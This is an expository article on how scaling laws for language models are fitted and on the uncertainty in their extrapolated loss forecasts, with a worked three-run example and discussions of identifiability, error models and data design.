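# Uncertainty bounds on scaling-law extrapolations from fitted parameters

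## How a scaling law is fitted and used to forecast

A scaling law is a formula that gives a language model's loss from the compute used to train it, or from its parameter count and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers train a set of small models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss at a target scale where nobody has yet trained a model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that a laboratory can typically afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and training data beforehand.

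Some forecasts of this kind are very accurate. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the web page of one model in the open Delphi suite, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the suite's largest run (25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens). The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. But a best-fit forecast doesn't include a margin of error. Other parameter values may fit the same ladder almost as well and give a different loss at the target scale, and a developer about to pay for the large run needs to know how much the loss could differ.

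### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

N stands for the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the model. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word pieces that the model processes during training. C is the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications. The three go together approximately as

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the factor of 6. Running the model forward over one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, for a total of about 6N per token. This count omits a term that is small for the models in that paper but grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

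The loss L measures how badly the model predicts text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and L is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.00 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5% for the actual next token, and a loss of 2.36 to about 9%.

The simplest scaling law has compute as its only variable:

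L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as compute grows without limit. The remainder, A·C^(−α), is the excess loss, which more compute can reduce. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that this shape follows from the single assumption that the excess loss falls with constant slope −α on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α).

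Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data, and for that they needed N and D separately. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is the entropy of natural text, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A·N^(−α) is the loss added by the model's finite size, however well it is trained. B·D^(−β) is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the paper also introduced.

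The two-variable law reduces to the one-variable law when every model in the ladder divides its compute between size and data in the way that minimizes loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the Chinchilla formula and minimizing L over N shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so they combine into a single power-law term in compute, with its own A and an exponent of αβ/(α+β). For the values above, this exponent is about 0.154, so a tenfold increase in compute leaves roughly 70% of the excess loss. A ladder that departs from the best division needs the two-variable law.

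### The standard fit

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula by a procedure now known as Chinchilla Approach 3, after its place among the three methods in their paper. It starts from the residual of each run i, the gap between the logarithm of the predicted loss L̂ᵢ and that of the measured loss Lᵢ:

rᵢ = log L̂ᵢ − log Lᵢ

Taking logarithms turns the gap into a relative error. A residual of 0.001 means a miss of about 0.1%, whether the loss is 3 or 2. Each residual then incurs a Huber penalty, which has two branches:

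H(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ δ

H(r) = δ·(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

with δ = 0.001. The sum or average of these penalties over all runs is the fitting loss, the number that the procedure tries to make as small as possible. (It measures how badly the curve misses the ladder, and has nothing to do with how well any language model predicts text.)

The penalty is half the squared error for misses below 0.1% and grows linearly above that. A run that misses by 1% adds 0.0000095, about a fifth of the 0.00005 that half the squared error would give. This limits how much a training run that went wrong can shift the curve. On a ladder whose losses scatter by much more than 0.1%, most residuals fall in the linear range, and the fit comes close to minimizing the average absolute error.

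The Chinchilla team set the threshold δ to 10⁻³. They found that a larger value made the curve follow the small runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs worse, while a smaller one changed nothing. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ and also settled on 10⁻³. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses 0.1, so typical residuals fall in the squared part of the Huber loss and the fit is nearly ordinary least squares. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) minimized squared error on the raw losses rather than their logarithms, and saw the same trends when they repeated the analysis with a Huber penalty. A different measure of misfit can still give a different forecast from the same runs.

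No closed formula gives the minimizing parameters, so a computer searches over α, β and the logarithms of A, B and E. Using logarithms keeps A, B and E positive and avoids numerical overflow. The search algorithm, L-BFGS, starts at a given point and moves toward lower fitting loss, using the slope of the loss and an estimate of its curvature built up from earlier steps. It stops at a local minimum, and the fitting loss can have several. Approach 3 therefore repeats the search from a grid of starting points: five values of log E between −1 and 1, six each of log A and log B between 0 and 25, and five each of α and β between 0 and 2. It runs all 5 × 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 searches and keeps the result with the lowest fitting loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found that even this loss can be well above the true minimum.

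*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies the recipe beyond text, to models of biological cells, again with δ = 10⁻³ and 4,500 starts. Fitting methods elsewhere vary more and are often hard to reconstruct. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves. Among the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most had fewer than 50.

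A low fitting loss is also weaker evidence of forecast accuracy than it may seem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to one set of runs and tested it on others with up to 1,024 times the compute. The average Huber penalty was 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs and 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the held-out runs at larger compute budgets. Penalties of this size come mostly from the linear part of the Huber function, so dividing by δ gives a rough typical error of a little under 1% on the fitted runs and around 9% on the larger ones. The result calls for some caution because the paper advocates a rival formula, but the comparison used the combination of data and optimizer on which the Chinchilla formula did best.

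### Four ways to be uncertain

A miss of 9% could have several causes, and an error bar on a scaling law may refer to any of four different things.

One kind of uncertainty is in a single parameter, such as the range of values for α or E that is consistent with the ladder. Hoffmann and colleagues gave ranges for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. They refitted on random samples of 80% of their data, 100 times over, and for the method that follows whole training curves, the middle 80% of the results ran from 0.488 to 0.502. (A later reanalysis judged the intervals for their Approach 3 implausibly narrow.) Such a range is useful for choosing a model size, but it does not translate directly into a range for the loss, because a forecast depends on all the parameters together, and an error in one can offset or add to an error in another.

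A second kind of uncertainty is in the curve at the target scale. If the formula is right, this is how far the average loss of many models trained at that scale could lie from the forecast, given the runs in the ladder. Zhao and Ren plot this uncertainty as a band for a synthetic ladder. The band widens with distance from the runs because a small error in the exponent matters more with each further factor of ten in scale. They treat the irreducible loss E as known, but in practice a fit has to estimate it too, which adds uncertainty that is correlated with the uncertainty in A and α.

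Even a perfectly known curve would not exactly predict the loss of a single new run, because two runs with the same settings but different random seeds, and so different starting weights or data order, end at slightly different losses. Estimates of this scatter differ widely. Five models of 1.1 billion parameters that the Chinchilla team trained on random subsets of its data had a mean final loss of 2.488 and a standard deviation of 0.0026, about 0.1%. Choshen and colleagues cite variation of up to 3.5% between random restarts of the same architecture. If the scatter is independent of the error in the curve, the variances add, so a standard error of 0.03 in the curve and a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs give a standard error of 0.05 for the new run's predicted loss. Fitting the curve to more small runs can reduce its error but not the scatter between runs.

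The last source of error is the form of the curve. The true relation between loss and compute may not be a constant plus a power law, and if it isn't, an uncertainty range that assumes this formula can be narrow but wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues observed a slight curvature in the frontier of lowest loss at each level of compute, which their power laws leave out. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extrapolated beyond its data and stay accurate.

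The final loss of a large run tests all four at once. Delphi's forecast missed by 0.2%, so their combined effect on the error was small in that case. That could be because the curve was correct or because errors happened to cancel.

### A ladder of three runs

An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, makes the uncertainty in the curve easier to follow. Let s be the number of decades (factors of ten) of compute above the smallest run. If C₀ is the compute of that run, then C = C₀·10^s, and the excess loss in the one-variable law becomes

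A·C^(−α) = [A·C₀^(−α)]·[10^(−α)]^s

The first bracket is a constant, the excess loss of the smallest run. It can take over the letter A. The second bracket is the fraction of the excess that survives each tenfold increase in compute; call it q. The law now reads

L = E + A·q^s

This is the same curve in more convenient coordinates. Mlodozeniec and Frei make an equivalent change of variables, also measuring from the smallest run. The ladder has three runs:

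| Decades above the smallest run (s) | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C₀ | 3.00 |
| 1 | 10·C₀ | 2.60 |
| 2 | 100·C₀ | 2.36 |

Putting each row into the law gives three equations in three unknowns:

E + A = 3.00

E + A·q = 2.60

E + A·q² = 2.36

Subtracting each equation from the one above it removes E:

A·(1 − q) = 3.00 − 2.60 = 0.40

A·q·(1 − q) = 2.60 − 2.36 = 0.24

Dividing the lower of these by the upper removes A:

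q = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6

Substitution then gives A = 0.40 / (1 − 0.6) = 1 and E = 3.00 − 1 = 2. In the original notation, α = −log₁₀ 0.6 ≈ 0.222, which is a somewhat steeper decline than the 0.154 derived from the Chinchilla values.

Now take s = 5 as the target scale, three decades beyond the largest run, so 1,000 times its compute. The factor is 0.6⁵ = 0.07776, and the forecast is

L = 2 + 1 × 0.07776 ≈ 2.078

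The curve passes exactly through all three points, so the fitting loss is zero and the choice between Huber and squared penalties makes no difference. This exact fit is no evidence for the law, because three parameters can match three points like these whether or not the law is true. No run is left over to check the form or estimate the noise. The forecast also depends heavily on E, which lies outside the range of the data. E accounts for 2.000 of the predicted 2.078, but the largest run in the ladder is still 0.36 above E.

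Real loss measurements have some error. An error of 0.01 would be 0.3% to 0.4% of each loss in the table. That is a few times the scatter among the five Chinchilla runs and far below the 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite. How far can that 2.078 move if each of the three losses could be off by 0.01?

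## Why the runs leave the parameters poorly constrained

Errors of 0.01 in the three losses can push the forecast of 2.078 down to 1.967 or up to 2.163. The higher figure results if the smallest and largest runs come out 0.01 too high and the middle run 0.01 too low. The opposite errors give the lower figure. Solving the three equations again for each set of losses gives these values:

| Losses | E | A | q | α | Forecast at s = 5 |
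|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00, 2.60, 2.36 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.222 | 2.078 |
| 3.01, 2.59, 2.37 | 2.128 | 0.882 | 0.524 | 0.281 | 2.163 |
| 2.99, 2.61, 2.35 | 1.787 | 1.203 | 0.684 | 0.165 | 1.967 |

The forecast always rises with the losses of the smallest and largest runs and falls with the loss of the middle run, so no other errors of up to 0.01 move it further.

### A lower floor or a faster decay

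Of the curves in the last two rows, one falls quickly toward a high floor and the other falls slowly toward a floor 0.341 lower. They are hard to tell apart within the ladder, where they differ by 0.02 at each of the three runs and by about 0.005 at s = 1.5, halfway between the second and third runs. Beyond the ladder, the gap grows to 0.083 at s = 3 and 0.196 at s = 5.

The ladder constrains E only through the bend of the curve. The fit uses q, the ratio of the second drop in loss to the first, to estimate how much further the loss can fall beyond the largest run. The small errors change the drops to 0.42 and 0.22, or to 0.38 and 0.26, so q becomes 0.52 or 0.68. The estimated remaining drop is then 0.24 or 0.56, respectively.

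Real ladders have the same problem. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion parameters, on simulated hardware that makes random errors. Even in their largest models, the loss due to finite size was still about half of E or more. They could not separate E from the other parameters, so they fixed it at about 1.5 in every fit, which they report made no qualitative difference to their results. Fixing E is riskier in a long-range forecast. In the three-run example, fixing E at a slightly wrong value and refitting A and q carries about 60% of the error in E into the forecast at s = 5.

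### Stiff and loose directions

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how strongly each run responds to each parameter. It has one row per run and one column per parameter, and each entry is the change in that run's predicted loss per unit change in that parameter. For L = E + A·q^s the derivatives are 1, q^s and A·s·q^(s−1). At the exact fit to the original losses they are:

| Run | E | A | q |
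|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| s = 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

Multiplying this table, J, by a small step in the parameters gives the resulting change in the three predicted losses. Some steps change the losses a lot, while others barely change them because the effects of the parameters nearly cancel. The largest singular value of J is the greatest change in the losses that a step of length 1 can produce, measured as the square root of the summed squares, and the smallest singular value is the least. The three singular values are 2.45, 0.97 and 0.067, so the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is about 36.

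A direction with a large singular value is stiff: a small step along it visibly spoils the fit. The stiffest direction here raises E, A and q together, which raises all the predicted losses. A direction with a small singular value is loose. The loosest one lowers E by 0.67 while raising A by 0.66 and q by 0.33, almost exactly the proportions in which the last two rows of the first table differ. Squared errors grow with the square of the step, so the fitting loss is about 36², or 1,300, times more sharply curved along the stiffest direction than along the loosest. (The Hessian, which records this curvature, is the starting point for the usual error bars.)

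A loose direction matters only if the forecast depends on it. To first order, moving one unit along the loosest direction changes the predicted loss by 0.015 at s = 1.5 and by 0.41 at s = 5, which is 27 times as much. Someone who wanted only the loss at s = 1.5 could therefore safely ignore the uncertainty in E.

For the same reason, a condition number alone is a poor guide to the error of a forecast. The condition number also depends on the units of the parameters, so measuring A in thousandths would change it without changing any prediction.

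### Tight predictions from loose parameters

Physicists and systems biologists call models with this property sloppy. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) examined published models of processes in living cells. In every one, the curvature of the fit varied by many orders of magnitude between the stiffest and loosest directions. Yet in a model of growth-factor signalling, fitting all the parameters together had given well-constrained predictions while leaving the individual parameters very uncertain. They advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

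Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010) explained the pattern in *Why Are Nonlinear Fits to Data So Challenging?* by treating a fit as a kind of interpolation. A smooth curve that has to pass close to several data points can vary little between them, whatever its parameters are. Each further point restricts the curve more, so the range of behaviour the model can still show becomes very narrow in most directions.

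This also explains why extrapolation is harder than interpolation. Runs at smaller and larger scales constrain an interpolated value, but a forecast at the target scale relies only on smaller runs. The advice to trust predictions over parameters therefore holds for predictions that depend on the stiff combinations of parameters, but the loss of a much larger model depends heavily on E, which the runs constrain poorly.

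### Structural and practical non-identifiability

Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter Identifiability, Parameter Estimation and Model Prediction for Differential Equation Models*, distinguish two reasons parameters can be hard to determine. A model is structurally non-identifiable if several parameter values would fit equally well even with infinite, perfect data. It is practically non-identifiable if such data would single out one value but the actual finite, noisy data do not.

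The three-run ladder has practical non-identifiability. Exact losses would determine E, A and α uniquely, so the range of forecasts comes only from measurement error.

One of Simpson and Baker's examples has almost the same mathematics, but its data constrain the parameters better. An object at 180°C cools toward room temperature, and the gap between the two shrinks exponentially, just as excess loss shrinks with s. They fitted the room temperature and the cooling rate to 11 noisy simulated measurements over 100 minutes. The best fit was 25.4°C and 0.053 per minute. Fixing the room temperature at 10°C lowered the best-fitting rate to 0.040, so a lower floor again went with a slower decay, but this fit was poor enough to fall outside their 95% region. By the last measurement, less than 1% of the original gap remained, so the object's temperature was nearly a direct measurement of the floor.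 In the three-run ladder, by contrast, 36% of the excess loss remains at the largest run.

More data of the same kind, or less noisy data, can fix practical non-identifiability, but structural non-identifiability requires a different kind of data or a formula with fewer parameters.

### Ladders with one ratio of tokens to parameters

The two-variable Chinchilla formula is structurally identifiable in general, but a common way of choosing the runs brings it close to losing that property. Many teams train every model in the ladder at the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out what this does to the fit. With k tokens per parameter, D = kN, and the formula becomes

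L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β were equal, the two middle terms would merge into (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α). The runs would then determine only the coefficient in brackets, which the paper calls ψ. Any A and B that give the same ψ would fit equally well, however many models the team trained at that ratio.

The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, differ by only 0.06. The Jacobian's column for A contains N^(−α) and its column for B contains D^(−β). Let u be the ratio of the second to the first in a given run. On a ladder with a single ratio,

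u = k^(−β)·N^(α−β)

so with these exponents u varies only as N^0.06. Over a 15-fold range of model sizes it changes by about 18%. The two columns are nearly proportional, and raising A while lowering B hardly affects any predicted loss.

Kricheli and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for least squares. They take the 2 × 2 part of JᵀJ (the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose) that belongs to A and B. Its eigenvalues are squared singular values, so its condition number κ is on the scale of the 1,300 above rather than the 36. Give each run a weight proportional to N^(−2α), and let m be the weighted mean of u² and V the weighted variance of u. Up to a common factor, the two eigenvalues add up to 1 + m and multiply to V. Dividing the square of their sum by their product gives

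κ + 2 + 1/κ = (1 + m)² / V

If u is nearly constant, V is close to zero and κ is very large. When all runs share a single ratio and the gap α−β is small, N^(α−β) is approximately 1 + (α−β)·ln N, so V shrinks with the square of the gap and κ grows with its inverse square. The smallest models get the most weight, which limits how much the largest ones can help.

For the Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes in the paper's experiments, κ lies between about 1,000 and 10,000. Fitting E, α and β as well worsens the conditioning, because the exponents add a second poorly constrained direction. In numerical calculations, the condition number of the full five-parameter problem grew as the inverse sixth power of the gap, though the paper proves only that it grows at least as fast as the inverse square. The computed confidence interval for A was roughly 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

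None of this need spoil a forecast at the ratio that the ladder used. Raising A by one unit and lowering B by k^β units leaves the loss at ratio k almost unchanged. At a different ratio k′ it changes the loss by about

N^(−α)·[1 − (k/k′)^β]

when the exponents are nearly equal. The bracket is zero at k′ = k and 0.48 at ten times the original ratio. A ladder at 20 tokens per parameter may therefore give a good forecast for a larger model at 20, and a poor one for a small model trained on far more text. It is also a weak basis for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens, because that means comparing many ratios.

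The same argument applies to other smooth measures of misfit, provided their curvature is nonzero at every residual. A Huber penalty meets this condition for residuals smaller than δ, where it is quadratic, but not for larger ones, where it is linear. The proof therefore does not carry over directly to Chinchilla-style fits with δ = 0.001 in which most residuals are larger than δ.

### What the experiments found

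Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections, and fitted four scaling formulas to them. They compared two ways of choosing the runs. The first used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The second paired each of ten model sizes with each of 12 dataset sizes, giving ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. The test runs used larger models, larger datasets, or both.

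The grid gave the lower test error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its root-mean-square test error averaged 0.156, against 0.237 for the fixed ratios, even though the fixed ratios fitted their own training runs more closely (about 0.17 against 0.20). The loose direction also affected estimates of the best model size. On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that this size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the grid fit implied 0.68. The grid's exponent is not a reliable reference value, because that fit put E at zero, the lowest value allowed.

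The 97.3% overstates the independent evidence, because the comparisons are 30 restarts of the fitting procedure for each of 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, and they reuse the same trained models. Still, the grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. The proof also covers a ladder with one ratio, while the experiment's weaker design had 12. For the formula from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper attributes the poor forecasts to bias (the fitted curve had the wrong shape away from its data) rather than to ill-conditioning.

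The grid's advantage depended heavily on where the test runs lay, as the theory would suggest. The grid did better in 98.7% of comparisons on test runs away from the fixed ratios and in 72.1% on runs that continued those ratios. For Wikipedia and RedPajama, a web-based collection, the two designs were about even on runs that continued the ratios.

The advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. When both designs had the same number of runs and the fixed ratios didn't meet the paper's criterion for spread, the grid did better in 68.5% of comparisons for the Chinchilla formula. On ten public sets of training losses, some including models of over a billion parameters, grid-like subsets did better in 50% of comparisons at the paper's standard threshold, and in 47% on the five sets of fully trained models. The geometry of the problem doesn't depend on model size, but the experiments haven't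 yet shown that its effect outweighs the other errors in large ladders.

### Which runs to add

The formula for κ shows that the runs lack variation in u, which training at a second, well-separated ratio would add. Kricheli and colleagues recommend two ratios far apart, with the same model sizes at both and half the runs at each. They aim for a κ of at most 100, which keeps the uncertainty along the looser direction within about ten times the uncertainty along the stiffer one.

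On ten of their model sizes, ratios of 20 and 400 give a κ of 27, and ratios of 20 and 100 give a κ of 80. Their quick test, which uses only the ratios, rejects the second pair, so they advise computing κ for the planned runs before training. Adding a third ratio in the middle reduces the spread somewhat but makes it possible to check the form of the curve. Repeating every run lowers the noise but doesn't change κ.

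A and B can be completely inseparable even if every run has a different ratio. Kricheli and colleagues show that this happens when D grows as N^(α/β), because u is then the same in every run. D grows this way along the compute-optimal path derived earlier from the Chinchilla formula, so A and B can't be estimated separately from compute-optimal runs alone. Some runs have to use models that are deliberately too small or too large for their compute budget.

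In the paper, 13 of the 24 published sets of runs that could be checked failed the quick test, three of them because they used a single ratio of tokens to parameters. One of these is DataDecide, a public suite trained at 100 tokens per parameter. On that suite, a five-parameter formula in N and D missed the results of the billion-parameter models by 230.8%, while a formula in compute alone missed by 6.5%. The compute-only formula is the better choice when a set of runs has only one ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, but a later refit to a digitised copy of their data gave a β of 0.366 instead of 0.285, so a wide spread of ratios does not guarantee the right coefficients.

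A second ratio separates A from B, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between E and the rate of decay. Reducing that trade-off requires runs over a wider range of scales, closer to the floor. If the three runs in the invented example were at s = 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the same pattern of 0.01 errors would move the forecast at s = 5 over a range of 0.039 instead of 0.196. But the largest run would use 100 times as much compute, and the target would be only one decade beyond it.

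## What the methods assume about compute and loss data

The three-run example assumes that each loss could be off by 0.01. A fit region similarly depends on a chosen tolerance, because it contains every parameter set whose fitting loss is within that tolerance of the best. For one synthetic ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei use a tolerance of 1%. All the forecasts from such a region are compatible with the fitting criterion, but the region alone doesn't determine how probable each one is. Assigning probabilities requires an error model, which describes how measured losses scatter around the true curve.

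Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson (2023), in *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework*, explain how the error model affects the fit. Under additive Gaussian errors, each measurement equals the curve plus a normal error with the same standard deviation σ at every point. Maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data viewed as a function of the parameters, is then the same as minimizing squared error. Log-normal errors multiply the curve, so the scatter is a constant percentage of the curve's value. Murphy and colleagues warn that the additive Gaussian assumption is often unjustified and can lead to poor estimates and physically impossible predictions.

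Given an error model, a tolerance on squared error corresponds to a drop in likelihood. Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the mean squared residual of the best fit to n runs. A parameter set with 1% more squared error then has a log-likelihood lower by n/200. The data are 78% as probable under that parameter set as under the best one if there are 50 runs, but only 0.7% as probable if there are 1,000. A 1% tolerance is therefore too strict with 50 runs, where it excludes many plausible parameter sets, and too loose with 1,000, where it admits implausible ones. Profile likelihood avoids this by deriving the tolerance from the error model.

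The effect of an error depends on how it is distributed over the ladder. In the three-run example, let e₀, e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the losses of the smallest, middle and largest runs. To first order, the Jacobian implies that the forecast at s = 5 changes by

1.18·e₀ − 4.32·e₁ + 4.14·e₂

Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 give the forecast a standard deviation of 0.061. An error of 0.01 in the same direction in all three runs moves the forecast by only 0.01, because the coefficients add up to 1.

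### The errors implied by the Huber penalty

The standard fit implicitly assumes a distribution for the residuals. Minimizing the sum of the Huber penalties H(r) maximizes the likelihood if the probability density of a residual r is proportional to exp(−H(r)/c), where the constant c sets the spread. For residuals up to δ in size, this density has the Gaussian form exp(−r²/2c). Beyond δ, it falls as exp(−δ|r|/c), like the tail of a Laplace distribution.

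With δ = 0.001, only residuals smaller than 0.1% fall in the Gaussian part. If residuals average 1% in size, about a tenth of them are that small, so the implied error distribution is close to Laplace. Least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, corresponds to Laplace errors.

A Laplace distribution assigns more probability to large errors than a Gaussian does, so one bad run has limited influence on the fitted curve. At four standard deviations from the mean, the Laplace density is 0.35% of its peak, compared with 0.03% for a Gaussian. But if the errors really are Gaussian, least absolute deviations needs about 57% more runs than least squares to reach the same precision in large samples.

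Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, compared penalties on 217 of the Chinchilla runs. The last column below uses their fitted parameters to forecast the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Penalty | E | α | β | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, raw losses | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 2.023 |
| Squared error, log losses | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 2.014 |
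| Huber | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 1.981 |

Taking the logarithm of the loss changes the forecast by less than 0.01, while the Huber penalty lowers it by 0.03 to 0.04. An error of fixed size in log loss is a fixed percentage of the loss, so the logarithm gives more weight to errors at lower losses. But losses vary so little within a ladder that the weight on a squared error rises by a factor of only 1.6 as the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.36.

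It is riskier to subtract E from the loss, take logarithms and fit a straight line, as some researchers do. Li and colleagues found that log transformations of this general kind are very common, and advise against them because they exaggerate errors at small values. In the three-run ladder, an error of 0.01 is 1% of the smallest run's excess loss and 2.8% of the largest run's, so a regression with equal weights gives the noise in the largest run too much influence.

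### How much the losses scatter

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained some of their smaller models with seven random seeds each. The scatter between seeds shrank as the loss fell. For the web-text dataset RefinedWeb, they set the standard deviation at 0.05 for losses above 7 and 0.002 for losses below 3. For OpenWebText2, another web-text dataset, the standard deviation went from 0.1 at a loss of 6 to 0.01 at a loss of 3.

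These figures are far below the variation of up to 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite, which would be about 0.1 at a loss of 3. The 3.5% is a maximum from published work, while Porian and colleagues measured a standard deviation in one controlled setup. Even so, the noise differs fivefold between the two text collections at the same loss, so a noise level taken from another study is a weak basis for an error bar.

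If noise falls with scale, a fit that assumes constant noise can give the wrong error bar even when its curve is unbiased. Suppose the noise standard deviations in the three-run ladder are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.053, but replacing all three with their root-mean-square value of 0.013 would give 0.081, which is about 50% larger.

Czech and colleagues tested whether noise varies with compute budget in six IsoFLOP experiments, which train models of several sizes at each of a few fixed budgets. The data came from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and four other sources. After fitting each experiment with Approach 3, they tested whether the residuals differed between budgets in location (a Kruskal–Wallis test) or in variance (a Levene test). Most experiments gave high p-values, and they concluded that there is no strong evidence that noise varies with budget.

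That is weaker than evidence of constant noise. They first removed outliers and adjusted the compute figures separately for each budget, which may have removed errors shared by all runs at a budget. Some budgets may have as few as six runs, and a comparison of two budgets that small could easily miss a doubling of the standard deviation.

Czech and colleagues based their simulated noise levels of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on the residuals. These levels are 5 to 25 times the 0.002 that Porian and colleagues assigned to low-loss RefinedWeb runs. The datasets differ, but seed noise probably explains only a small part of the misfit. The rest could come from uneven tuning, inaccurate data or a formula of slightly the wrong shape, and errors from those sources may not be independent.

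A finite validation set adds a further error, which Porian and colleagues estimate at 0.001 to 0.002. All the runs share the same held-out text, so if it is slightly harder than average, every loss rises by about the same amount, and so do E and the forecast. The error cancels if the developer later tests the large model on the same text. Treating the error as independent between runs would multiply it by about six in the three-run forecast and make the error bar too wide.

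### Many checkpoints, few runs

Errors that checkpoints share usually make an error bar too narrow. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model partway through training, and many studies use several from each run as separate data points. Checkpoints from the same run share a random seed, a data order and a learning rate, so a run that does badly at one checkpoint is likely to do badly at the next.

Take five runs with 20 checkpoints each, 100 points in all. Let the errors of any two checkpoints in the same run have a correlation ρ of 0.8, and let different runs be independent. For estimating an average level, m checkpoints are worth

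m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

independent points. Here that is 20/16.2, or 1.23 per run, so the effective sample size is about 6. An error bar that assumes 100 independent points is too narrow by a factor of four. More checkpoints barely help, because a run can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 1.25 points.

Checkpoints are more informative about the shape of a single training curve, because subtracting one checkpoint's loss from another's cancels any error that raises the whole curve. They can therefore help estimate β, the exponent for training tokens, more than this calculation suggests.

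Intermediate checkpoints can also improve forecasts. Choshen and colleagues collected 1.9 million training steps from 485 models and found that fits to intermediate checkpoints predicted large models substantially better than fits to the end of training alone. But the earliest checkpoints made predictions worse. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to 4–10%. In refits by Li and colleagues, mid-training checkpoints only sometimes made the fit more stable. Checkpoints from the same run are still not independent, and a single bad run can shift the whole fit. Choshen and colleagues saw this in the Pythia family, where cross-validation within the family failed to identify the bad run.

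Points read from published figures can also share errors. Li and colleagues used 245 Chinchilla points that other researchers had extracted from a vector graphic, and they note that the extraction may have introduced errors. Czech and colleagues extracted the Llama 3 points similarly. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the optimal number of training tokens, which matches the published 0.537, so any reading errors had little effect on that result. A misread axis would be more serious than random errors in individual points. Misreading the spacing of a logarithmic compute axis changes every distance along it by the same factor, which rescales the fitted exponent.

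### Errors in compute

Most fits treat compute as exact. A constant-factor error, such as every compute figure being 20% too low, changes A but not E or α. The forecast also stays the same, provided that the developer counts the target's compute in the same way.

Random errors in compute mainly add scatter. In the three-run ladder, a 10% error in compute is equivalent to an error of about 0.02 in the smallest run's loss and 0.008 in the largest run's. Random errors in compute also flatten the slope of a straight-line regression. For runs spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, independent errors of 10% reduce the slope by only about 0.1%.

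An error in measured compute that changes with scale is worse than a constant percentage error. If the ratio of recorded to actual compute grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, the fitted exponent is 4% too low, and adding runs over the same range doesn't correct it.

An earlier web version of the Czech paper, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, shows the same distinction with a different error. Approach 2 fits a parabola to loss against log model size at each compute budget, takes its lowest point, and fits a power law through those points. On noise-free data, centring every set of runs at three times the best token count left the exponent correct but made the token forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs 2.6% too high. When the offset grew with the budget, the exponent was wrong, so the error increased as the forecast extended further.

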